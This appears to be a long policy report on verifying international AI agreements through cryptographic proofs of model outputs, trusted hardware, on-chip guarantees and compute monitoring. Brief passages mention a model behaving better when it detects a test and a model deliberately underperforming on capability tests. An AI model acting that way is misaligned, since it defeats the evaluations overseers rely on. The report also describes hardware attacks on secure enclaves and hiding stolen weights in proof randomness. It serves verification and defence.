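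A state that refuses an inspection to protect its secrets can also look as if it is cheating. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice tends to. Whether this is fair depends on how risky the inspection is for an honest state. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating, and that cheating states always refuse. If 60% of honest states would also refuse, to protect their secrets, a refusal raises the chance of cheating only to 29%. If the inspection is safe enough that only 5% of honest states would refuse, a refusal raises it to 83%. Protecting secrets during inspections therefore makes a refusal much stronger evidence of cheating.

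Good security can make verification harder because it also stops the spying that states use to check on each other. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six layers of verification, and Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The shielded, windowless buildings in the SL5 draft would hide a forbidden training run as well as they hide the weights. A state that builds them has to offer its rival some other evidence of compliance, or the rival will know less than before.

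The 1972 agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding weapons from them, but let both keep the weapons' designs secret. An AI agreement could similarly require data centres to leave their power lines and cooling equipment visible from above while the model weights stay behind shielding. This would help a rival estimate a site's computing capacity, but the rival would still need another way to find out what the site was computing.

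## Proving compliance with cryptography

A developer that keeps its model's weights secure can still give outsiders cryptographic proof of claims about the model. For example, an auditor may want to check that the model a developer serves is the one that passed a test. An auditor with a copy of the weights could check this by running the model, but thieves could then steal that copy. A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check the claim without receiving the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help show whether developers are complying with rules on the pace of AI development.

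### Committing before the test

The developer first has to establish which model the claim is about by publishing a commitment, a short value computed from the weights. The commitment has to be binding, so that the developer can't later find different weights that match it, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the weights from it.

A plain hash is binding, but it doesn't hide contents that someone can guess. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that weights stored as small whole numbers take few possible values, so an auditor could confirm a guess about a row by computing its commitment and comparing it with the published one. They mix a fresh random number into each row's commitment, which makes the published value equally consistent with every possible row.

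In one procedure, the auditor first decides how to score the model and what counts as a pass. The developer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't swap in a model that has memorised them. The developer runs the test and sends back the score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

To show that customers are using the model that was tested, the developer attaches a proof to each answer that weights matching the same commitment produced it. This system could in principle handle the test as well, because the auditor could send the questions like any customer and grade the replies. Proving only the score, however, keeps the auditor from seeing the replies, which might contain working instructions for a weapon.

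### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Two of the three properties that cryptographers require of such a proof are completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the committed weights gave the reported score, an honest developer can produce a proof that the auditor accepts. Soundness means that if they gave a different score, a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of getting a false proof accepted. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts that chance at about 2^−103, or one in 10^31, for the system it describes.

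Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. A proof meets the formal test if somebody who knew only the score could write a fake record of the exchange that nobody could tell from a real one. If so, the real record can't contain anything useful about the weights. The faker can't cheat an auditor this way, because writing the fake requires choosing the auditor's random questions in advance.

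### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Language models spend most of their computing power on multiplying matrices. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. Suppose a developer claims that *AB* = *C* for these matrices, where the last entry of *C* is wrong:

| | *A* | *B* | Claimed *C* | True *AB* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
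| Second row | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 10, 9 | 10, 8 |

The checker can avoid multiplying *A* by *B* by picking a vector *r*, computing *Br* and then *A*(*Br*), and comparing the result with *Cr*. With *r* = (1, 1), *Br* is (2, 3) and *A*(*Br*) is (8, 18), but *Cr* is (8, 19), which exposes the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both results are (4, 10) and the checker misses the error, because the column that contains the wrong entry is multiplied by zero.

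In this example, the check misses the error only if the second entry of *r* is zero. If the checker draws the entries at random from a field of *p* elements, where arithmetic wraps around at the prime *p*, the chance of a miss is 1/*p*. For any other false *C*, the chance is at most 1/*p*. Solberg's *p* is about 2.1 billion. Repeating the check with a fresh vector squares the chance of a miss.

The check's advantage grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. The check takes three matrix-vector products, or 300 million multiplications, which is about 3,300 times fewer.

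The developer must fix *C* before learning *r*. If it knew that *r* would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of *C*. The prime *p* must also be larger than the numbers in the calculation, because numbers that differ by a multiple of *p* count as equal. If *p* were 7, a false entry of 15 would pass for the correct value, 8. Solberg therefore had to prove limits on every intermediate number in the model.

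### Making the check reveal nothing

Freivalds' test isn't zero-knowledge, because the checker needs *B*, which in a language model would hold the weights. Even if the developer computes *Br* and sends only the result, two checks can reveal the whole 2 × 2 matrix in this example. For *r* = (1, 0), the result is (2, 1), the first column of *B*. For *r* = (1, 1), it is (2, 3), and subtracting the first column leaves (0, 2), the second column.

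Larger systems can leak the same way, but more slowly. Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. He therefore recommends the current system only for open models.

The developer stops the leak by giving the checker hiding commitments instead of the matrices. The two sides then use a procedure called sumcheck to reduce the claim about the product to a claim about a few numbers. For example, the true value of the disputed entry is 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8. The developer turns the row (3, 4) into the line *a*(*x*) = 3 + *x*, which equals 3 at *x* = 0 and 4 at *x* = 1, and turns the column (0, 2) into *b*(*x*) = 2*x* in the same way. Multiplying the lines gives the curve 2*x*² + 6*x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8.

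A developer who claims 9 has to send a different curve, such as 2*x*² + 7*x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The checker then picks a random *x*, say 5. The false curve gives 85, while *a*(5) × *b*(5) = 8 × 10 = 80. Two different curves of this kind can agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/*p*. Longer rows need more rounds. Each round halves the length of the row, so a row of 4,096 entries takes 12 rounds.

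The developer still has to prove that the committed row and column give 8 and 10 at *x* = 5, using the commitments rather than showing the row or column. It also adds random masks to the curves so that they reveal only that they pass. As Liang and colleagues describe the method, each such step still seems to disclose a table's value at one random point. Unless the developer masks those values too, repeated audits could slowly expose the weights.

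### From one product to a whole model

A proof for a complete model links many of these checks, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. Each step turns a claim about a layer's output into one claim about that layer's weights and another about its input, which is the previous layer's output. The chain ends at the question, which both sides know. A false score therefore leads to a false claim about the committed weights or the question, unless the developer is extremely lucky.

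Some steps in a model, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, aren't multiplications or additions. For these steps, the proof shows that every pair of input and output appears in a public table. The auditor builds the tables independently, since a developer who could choose them could change the model. In zkLLMPoT, softmax takes 56–64% of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights.

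These proofs cover whole-number arithmetic, but ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, so the developer has to make an integer version of its model, which behaves slightly differently. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, agrees with the original's top choice of next token 86.3% of the time. On the MMLU exam, his integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals.

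To prove the claim about the served model, the developer has to test and serve the same version. If it tests the integer version but serves the original, the proof is about a model that customers never use. The developer therefore has to accept any loss of quality from serving the integer version.

### What the current systems prove

Anthropic released its system, FlashProve, as open-source software in November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg's paper compares it with Sable in detail. Both prove answers, whereas zkLLMPoT proves a score:

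| System | What it proves about the committed model | Largest model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | Its score on 512 tokens of text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | By design |
| FlashProve | Its top choice for the token after a 1,024-token text | 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | Yes |
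| Sable | That it wrote the whole reply | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

Checking takes less than half a second for zkLLMPoT. For Sable's 4,096-token proof, it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

The 131 seconds for zkLLMPoT is the sum of separately timed operations on synthetic numbers, with some of the times interpolated. It is a good estimate of how long the operations take, but Liang and colleagues didn't time a complete proof for a real model of that size. It also leaves out committing to the weights, which the developer has to do only once per model. That takes a little over two minutes per billion weights, or about half an hour for this model. At the same rate, a model as large as Kimi K3 would take four to five days on one graphics processor, so commitments shouldn't be a barrier at frontier scale.

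FlashProve covers by far the largest model, but its default proof covers a single token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. This setting doesn't check the random choice of tokens or detect whether a reply has been cut short. Sable covers the random choices and the point where the reply stops.

FlashProve's commitment can also serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 texts per batch, that is about 16.5 million proofs, which a popular chatbot could use up in less than a day if it attached one to every answer.

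Proofs of model runs have quickly become faster. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token. Much of this speed depends on graphics processors and software designed for them. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token run of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with fewer than a billion weights, took almost nine minutes on 32 ordinary processor threads.

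### Proofs about training and data

A regulator might also want proof that a developer trained a model on approved data. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a hospital that signs a description of a dataset and gives the dataset and the signed description to an AI company. The company trains an existing model further on the data and makes a cryptographic commitment to the changes in the model's weights. It then multiplies those changes by numbers that depend on the signed description, which produces a kind of fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the signature is valid and that the company calculated the fingerprint correctly.

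The proof doesn't cover the training itself, so it is weaker than it sounds. A company that held the signed dataset could apparently train a model on other data, calculate a fingerprint of its weights and still produce a valid proof. The proof also links an answer to the dataset's description without showing that the model wrote the answer. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining their method with proofs of training and inference, which would address both problems but lose much of the method's speed.

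They tested the method on a laptop, using a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. One of their tables lists a proving time of 1.45 seconds and a checking time of about one second. Another lists 122 seconds for proving and 1.5 seconds for checking, with no explanation of the difference. Even the slower time is practical, but the proof doesn't help a regulator much because the claim it proves is weak.

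Proving every step of training is possible only for tiny models. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that needed 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, even though the network is more than a thousand times smaller than a 13-billion-weight language model.

Two states that wanted to cap the computation used in training couldn't rely on these proofs yet. A test score shows what the finished model can do, and a signed dataset shows where some of the data came from, but neither shows how many operations the developer used to train the model.

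### Proving a sample of answers

Proving an answer takes much more computation than producing it. For Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Pogorelec reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A company that proved every answer would need dozens of times as many chips as it needs to produce the answers.

The developer could instead prove a random sample of its answers. If it secretly used a different model for 1% of them, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so the whole sample would cost about $19 for his 32-billion-weight model. The developer must record every answer before it learns which ones the auditor will check, and the auditor must treat a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise the developer could use the approved model only for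 the answers it has to prove.

Sampling alone doesn't remove the need to serve a model that uses integer arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that commercial services use rounded arithmetic, so an honest provider would sometimes be unable to prove its own answers. Song's design leaves the serving software unchanged, records the calculation and proves randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for rounding errors.

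In exchange, the guarantee is looser. Under Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. The settings would still catch a provider that used a cheaper model for the whole answer, which is the kind of cheating Song mainly wants to prevent. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

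The design is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and Song hasn't yet shown that this faster version is zero-knowledge. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that needs even less computation and takes 12 milliseconds to verify, but each proof includes some of the model's weights. For a closed model, attestation by a trusted chip can replace the proof and needs less computation, provided the auditor trusts the chip's maker.

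### Keeping the test secret as well

In zkLLMPoT, the developer sees the auditor's test texts after committing to the model's weights. The auditor can't safely reuse those texts on a later model, because the developer may have trained that model on them. Secure multi-party computation avoids this problem by letting several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs.

Each party splits its secrets into random-looking shares. A developer might split a weight of 7 into 12 and −5, keep one share and give the auditor the other. The auditor splits the test questions the same way. Each party can add shares by itself, but the two must exchange messages to multiply secret numbers. At the end they combine only the shares of the score, so the auditor never learns the weights and the developer never learns the questions.

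Exchanging messages makes this slow over long distances. If each of a model's 64 layers needed ten exchanges and each exchange took a twentieth of a second, a single token would take 32 seconds. Namazi and colleagues also object that all parties must stay connected throughout. Martic and colleagues cited an overhead of more than 24 times, which is no worse than that of today's zero-knowledge proofs, so delays and network traffic may be the bigger obstacle.

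With multi-party computation alone, a developer could enter a harmless model for the test and serve a different one. To prevent this, the computation also has to check that the model's weights match the published commitment. The result convinces only the parties who took part, whereas anyone can check a published zero-knowledge proof later. It is therefore reasonable to use multi-party computation for tests that have to stay secret and zero-knowledge proofs for the answers that customers receive.

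### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only the committed model. A developer could prove that every answer from one data centre came from that model while running a more dangerous one in another. To find an undeclared model, inspectors need to know what the developer's chips are computing, and may have to rerun some of the computations.

Proving a test result cryptographically also doesn't make the test itself any better. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, it has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 randomly chosen prompts. If it behaves better when it detects a test, the developer can produce a valid proof of a misleading score without cheating. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

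Today's proof systems are best suited to short tests. Sable handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens and FlashProve up to 1,024, but an AI agent trying to break into a network may read and write far more. The agent also uses other software, and the proofs don't show that the results from that software are genuine.

Proofs can reveal secrets other than the weights. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which many companies treat as an algorithmic insight. Song also tries to hide details such as the number of layers, but currently reveals some of the model's rough dimensions.

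The machine that makes the proofs needs the weights and a full record of the calculation, so it belongs inside the secure facility. The proofs then count against the limit on outgoing data. A FlashProve proof is about 18.8 megabytes, so a facility with a limit of 1 gigabyte a day could send out 53 of them and nothing else. The same limit would allow seven of Sable's 4,096-token proofs. A thief who controlled the proving machine might also hide stolen weights in the random numbers that zero-knowledge proofs need, because encrypted weights look random too.

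Finally, the software can contain mistakes even if the mathematics is right. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that FlashProve's protocol has all three required properties. They tested the programs that carry out the protocol but did not prove them correct. Each rival would probably have to write its own checking program, for the same reason that Aarne and Petrie want each bloc to make its own processor.

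### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that one of its models had found about lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which much of the newest encryption is based. The main result is a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain problems about lattices with a regular structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that this method doesn't break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it expects the attack to improve.

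The effect on AI verification depends on the mathematics behind each tool:

| Tool | Basis of its security | Effect of the lattice attack |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve and Sable | Hash functions | None known |
| zkLLMPoT and ZKPROV | Elliptic curves | None known, but a large quantum computer could already break them with older methods |
| Computing on encrypted data | Usually structured lattices | Most exposed, so designers need to check their particular schemes |
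| Multi-party computation on secret shares | An honest majority, in some versions | None on the shares, though the parties' encrypted connections may need review |

Other discoveries that week may matter more for elliptic curves. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that unpublished findings about cryptography already in use led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If the findings concern elliptic curves, they would affect zkLLMPoT and ZKPROV but probably not the hash-based systems.

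Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would harm the auditor more than the developer. In zkLLMPoT, the random number in each commitment hides the weights no matter how much computing power an attacker has, so the break wouldn't let anyone extract the weights from an old commitment. But the commitment would no longer be binding, so a developer could claim to have committed to different weights all along and prove a good score for a model that was never tested. A long-lasting agreement should therefore use hash-based commitments, or have developers make new commitments before elliptic curves are broken.

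## Testing models inside trusted hardware

Testing a model inside trusted hardware takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip runs the model normally and signs a statement about what it ran. But anyone who relies on that statement has to trust the chip's maker and the people with physical access to the machine.

### How a chip shows what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Each time the processor starts, it creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the TEE holds. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read. A cloud company's technician who copied the memory would get only encrypted data, so a developer that rents the company's machines could place less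 trust in its staff.

An auditor also needs to know what is running inside. Attestation shows this in five steps:

1. While the TEE starts up, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The auditor sends the TEE a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. A reply containing it must be new, so a cheat can't replay an old one.
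3. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and a public encryption key that the TEE has just created.
4. The auditor checks the signature, then checks that the chip's maker has issued a certificate for the key behind it. That key comes from secret numbers that the maker burned into the chip.
5. The auditor compares the measurements with the expected ones. If they all match, the auditor encrypts the test with the TEE's public key, so that only this TEE can read it.

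The measurements are useful only if the auditor knows which software they stand for. Developers can publish source code so that anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. One honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. Nobody outside the chip companies can check the lowest layers this way, such as the processor's firmware, because the companies keep that code secret.

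The software itself must also be secure. If it allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report.

### A protocol for secret tests of secret models

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these steps to test a model without revealing its weights to the auditor or the test to the developer. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the questions and the scoring program. A new TEE then starts, and both the developer and the auditor check its report. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.

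The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps either party's code from interfering with the rest of the system. The TEE releases only one overall result. The chip signs a statement linking that result to hashes of the model and the test, and the TEE publishes the statement in a public log.

Releasing a single result also limits what a dishonest auditor could steal. Even if the scoring program hid model weights in the score, a 64-bit score could hold only 16 four-bit weights.

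When a customer later uses the model, another TEE loads the weights and stops if their hash doesn't match the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement that ties it to the question, the model and the published score. A customer who gets a dangerous answer can therefore show a regulator that an audited model produced it. A developer could still serve a different model to customers who never check these statements, and customers could still distil the model by training another one on its answers.

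The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic answers. Amazon's TEE had no graphics processor, so the prototype was very slow:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
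| TEE on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four similar cores without a TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor without a TEE, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

A test that produced 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the graphics processor, and would cost roughly 48 times as much in the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues report a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the graphics processor with ordinary cores outside a TEE. Using a TEE instead of those cores only about doubles the cost, mainly because the TEE needs a larger machine.

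Compression probably explains part of the lower MMLU score. The protocol lets a developer test a compressed copy and serve the full model, as long as a TEE made the copy and signed a statement linking the two. That makes large models easier to test, but the published score comes from a slightly different model than the one customers use.

### Trials with Anthropic and Google

Staff from Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had already tried a simpler arrangement in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which the non-profit OpenMined ran with its PySyft software. The trial used a TEE in Microsoft's cloud that combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor with this kind of protection.

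The arrangement was meant to hide Anthropic's weights from the institute and the institute's test data from Anthropic. Neither side risked a real secret, because Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of the model and data, and both organisations read and approved it. The actual model and data then went into the TEE through encrypted connections. Only the researcher who had proposed the test received the result, and the TEE shut down.

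The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a joint test and run it, but not that either would trust the system with something valuable. Anthropic's side also revealed the model's architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter for Claude.

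Google DeepMind went further by putting a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into a TEE, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts.

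Google and the evaluators had code to hide as well as data. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its program, as long as those parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions do ordinary calculations and can't send data out of the TEE, so the other side can accept the hidden code without reading it.

This didn't fully work for Gemini, because the model depends on Google's own functions and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about the gap and went ahead. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the TEE's operating system exactly. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was the developer, the cloud host and the verifier. The setup protected the evaluators from careless logging much better than sending prompts to Gemini in the usual way would have, but it was weaker against deliberate cheating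 by Google.

At least one of these gaps is easy to close. Two months before the announcement, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reported that customers of the same Google product could have Intel verify the reports instead. Legal agreements and code review may be harder to speed up, and Trask and colleagues now consider them a bigger obstacle than computing power.

### Checking how a company fine-tuned a model

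A company that wants to fine-tune a closed model (train it further on the company's own data) usually has to send the data to the developer and trust the developer to do the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a way to check the work afterwards. Its system, AFTUNE, is designed for TEEs on ordinary processors, which can't hold a whole large model.

The developer trains the model on its usual chips. AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, for example four of the model's layers over three training steps, and saves the numbers that enter and leave each block. The developer sends the customer hashes of these numbers, so it can't change the numbers later without the customer being able to detect it.

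Later, the customer chooses some blocks to check. A TEE on the developer's side loads only those blocks, compares the saved numbers with the hashes and repeats the calculations. It allows for small rounding differences and tells the customer only whether the results match, so the weights stay secret. The customer can check the finished model's answers in the same way, since a developer could fine-tune honestly and then serve a model that is cheaper to run.

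Suppose a model has 80 layers and trains for 3,000 steps, which makes 20,000 blocks of this size. A random check of 200 blocks has about a 95% chance of including at least one where the developer cheated if it cheated in 300, but only a 1% chance if it cheated in one. A developer that could plant a backdoor by altering a few blocks would probably escape detection unless the customer checked far more of them.

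AFTUNE can show only that the developer trained the model as agreed. The customer supplies the data and settings, and a model trained to those specifications can still be dangerous.

### What the newest chips support

Jin and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that large models don't fit in a TEE, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that TEEs didn't work across several graphics processors. NVIDIA's newer chips have removed much of this limit for running models:

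| NVIDIA system | Chips protected together | Encrypted links between them |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers | 8 | No |
| B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, a full rack | Yes |

NVIDIA left the links in its older eight-chip mode unencrypted to make it faster. On the B300, encryption seems to slow the system only slightly. In the company's tests, reported in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, turning on the protection reduced the output of an open model with 397 billion weights by 1% to 7.5%. These are the seller's own figures, but even a loss several times larger would be small compared with the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

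Vera Rubin is now in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, and Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's protection. An evaluator could therefore test a very large model inside one protected rack.

Training is still a problem. A run on 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 of these racks, whose TEEs would have to check one another and encrypt all traffic between them. The 2024 trial's organisers also warned that the timing of encrypted messages between chips might reveal proprietary details. For large training runs, and for chips from companies with weaker protection, checking samples as AFTUNE does may be more practical.

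### Where trusted hardware can fail

Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's maker. If a maker leaked its certification keys or gave them to a government, someone could sign convincing reports about TEEs that don't exist. Trask and colleagues argue that the protection holds as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire. That assumption is reasonable for two companies testing a chatbot, but much harder for China to accept in an agreement with the United States, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American.

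Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on TEEs from several manufacturers. This makes results harder to fake but secrets easier to steal, because every TEE receives a copy of them. Suppose three TEEs each have an independent 10% chance of being compromised. An attacker who had to fake all three reports would have a 0.1% chance of success, but there would be a 27% chance that at least one TEE leaked the model.

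NVIDIA's graphics processors also rely on the host, the ordinary processor that manages them. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say the host must be an Intel or AMD processor with its own TEE. Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, depends on the host's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw in an Intel or AMD product could therefore expose a model running on an NVIDIA chip. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the host.

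Makers of commercial TEEs don't promise to stop physical attacks. In 2025, several teams of researchers got past TEEs made by the leading processor companies by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. In some cases they extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one to a remote auditor.

This weakness matters most when the party suspected of cheating controls the data centre. An outside hacker can't easily attach a device to a server's memory, but a developer testing its model in its own data centre can, and so can a state that hosts the machines under a treaty. A neutral site guarded by both sides would help, but a developer might refuse to send its weights there if a guard could use the same attack to steal them.

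Mistakes in the surrounding software can be as damaging as weaknesses in the chip. WhatsApp uses AI inside AMD and NVIDIA TEEs to summarise private messages, so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, cannot read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in that system, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protection. A small evaluator is unlikely to have Meta's engineers or audit budget.

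### Putting a guarantee on every chip

A TEE protects one test on one machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes fitting every advanced AI chip with equipment that can support claims about all the work the chip does. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the study of these guarantees, known as flexHEG.

In one proposed design, each AI chip sits in a protective enclosure with a second, simpler computer called a guarantee processor. All data going to and from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check the data against a rule and sign the result. Many guarantee processors could combine their records to show that training a model took fewer than a set number of operations, without revealing the exact number. The design would be open so that rival states could inspect it themselves.

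If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. The device can then no longer sign valid reports, which reveals the tampering, but the AI chip may still work. In a stricter version, the circuit also blows microscopic fuses that destroy the chip.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Part II* of the study that enclosures that reveal tampering are enough for checking what chips have done, but that promises about future use require chips that destroy themselves when tampered with. Suppose a state promises to limit training for five years and openly abandons the promise after two. Enclosures that only reveal tampering would alert its rivals, but the state could still remove them and use the chips for a forbidden training run. It could not do this if tampering made the chips destroy themselves.

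The stricter version makes false alarms expensive. If one chip in 1,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them. An adversary might also try to trigger the fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

They suggest several uses for the equipment:

- Chips could prove roughly where they are, which would make smuggling easier to detect.
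- A model could leave a chip only in encrypted form, and only approved chips could decrypt it.
- Chips could stop a large training run unless the developer held a valid licence or several states had approved it.
- During training, chips could test a model's abilities and stop if it passed an agreed limit. This would work only if the model couldn't deliberately do badly on the test.

Controlled copying could also give a lagging state a reason to sign an agreement. The leading state could let it run a powerful model on its own flexHEG chips, and couldn't later withdraw that access. The lagging state could use the model in private but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards.

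### Abuse, cost and delay

The same equipment would give enormous power to whoever controls the rules. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that should be, and the options range from the chip's owner to a group of states. They suggest that a chip could be designed to stop working unless it receives an update every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down a country's AI industry by refusing to sign. Requiring several states to approve rule changes would make it harder for one of them to impose a new restriction, but any state with a veto could still block a routine update. One safeguard Petrie and colleagues propose is a set of permitted uses that nobody can later revoke.

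Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally tolerate a 1–2% increase in costs, or 5% if regulation required it. They think 20% might be acceptable with strong political support. For a $10 billion data centre, those increases would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. Nobody yet knows how much the guarantee processor would slow a chip down. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that an attacker who defeats the guarantee processor defeats the whole system.

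Ansari describes an alternative proposal that spreads control across the chip through 10,000 small blocks, each of which would have to approve the chip's work. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to disable many blocks instead of one processor, but the blocks would be exposed across the chip's surface, with no single enclosure around them.

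The strongest practical objection to flexHEG is probably how long it would take to deploy. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that a version built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips at the frontier, from when a manufacturer started work. In April 2026, Ansari judged that this kind of on-chip metering still lacked a working prototype. He cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread. If work had begun that month, the chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034.

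Petrie and Aarne discuss faster options that offer weaker protection. Engineers could replace a part of existing servers, such as the network card, with a guarantee processor, but an owner could separate it from the AI chip more easily than a built-in one. New firmware would be even faster, but an attacker can sometimes install unauthorised firmware by disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature.

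Ansari thinks governments should aim to detect tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than wait for unbreakable hardware. For domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, he suggests starting with the counters that chips like the H100 already use to track their operations. Engineers designed those counters to find faults, so he considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

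## Checking what a data centre computes

A state that doesn't trust attestation from its rival's chips needs another way to check what they computed. The owner declares what its data centre has computed, and the verifier checks logs, network traffic and electricity use for signs that the declaration is false or incomplete.

### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the scheme that much later work builds on. Under this scheme, each chip's firmware copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory at random moments during training, about once every ten days. The firmware hashes the copy and stores the hash where the chip's owner can't alter it. The owner keeps the copy and a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints of the full weights saved during training.

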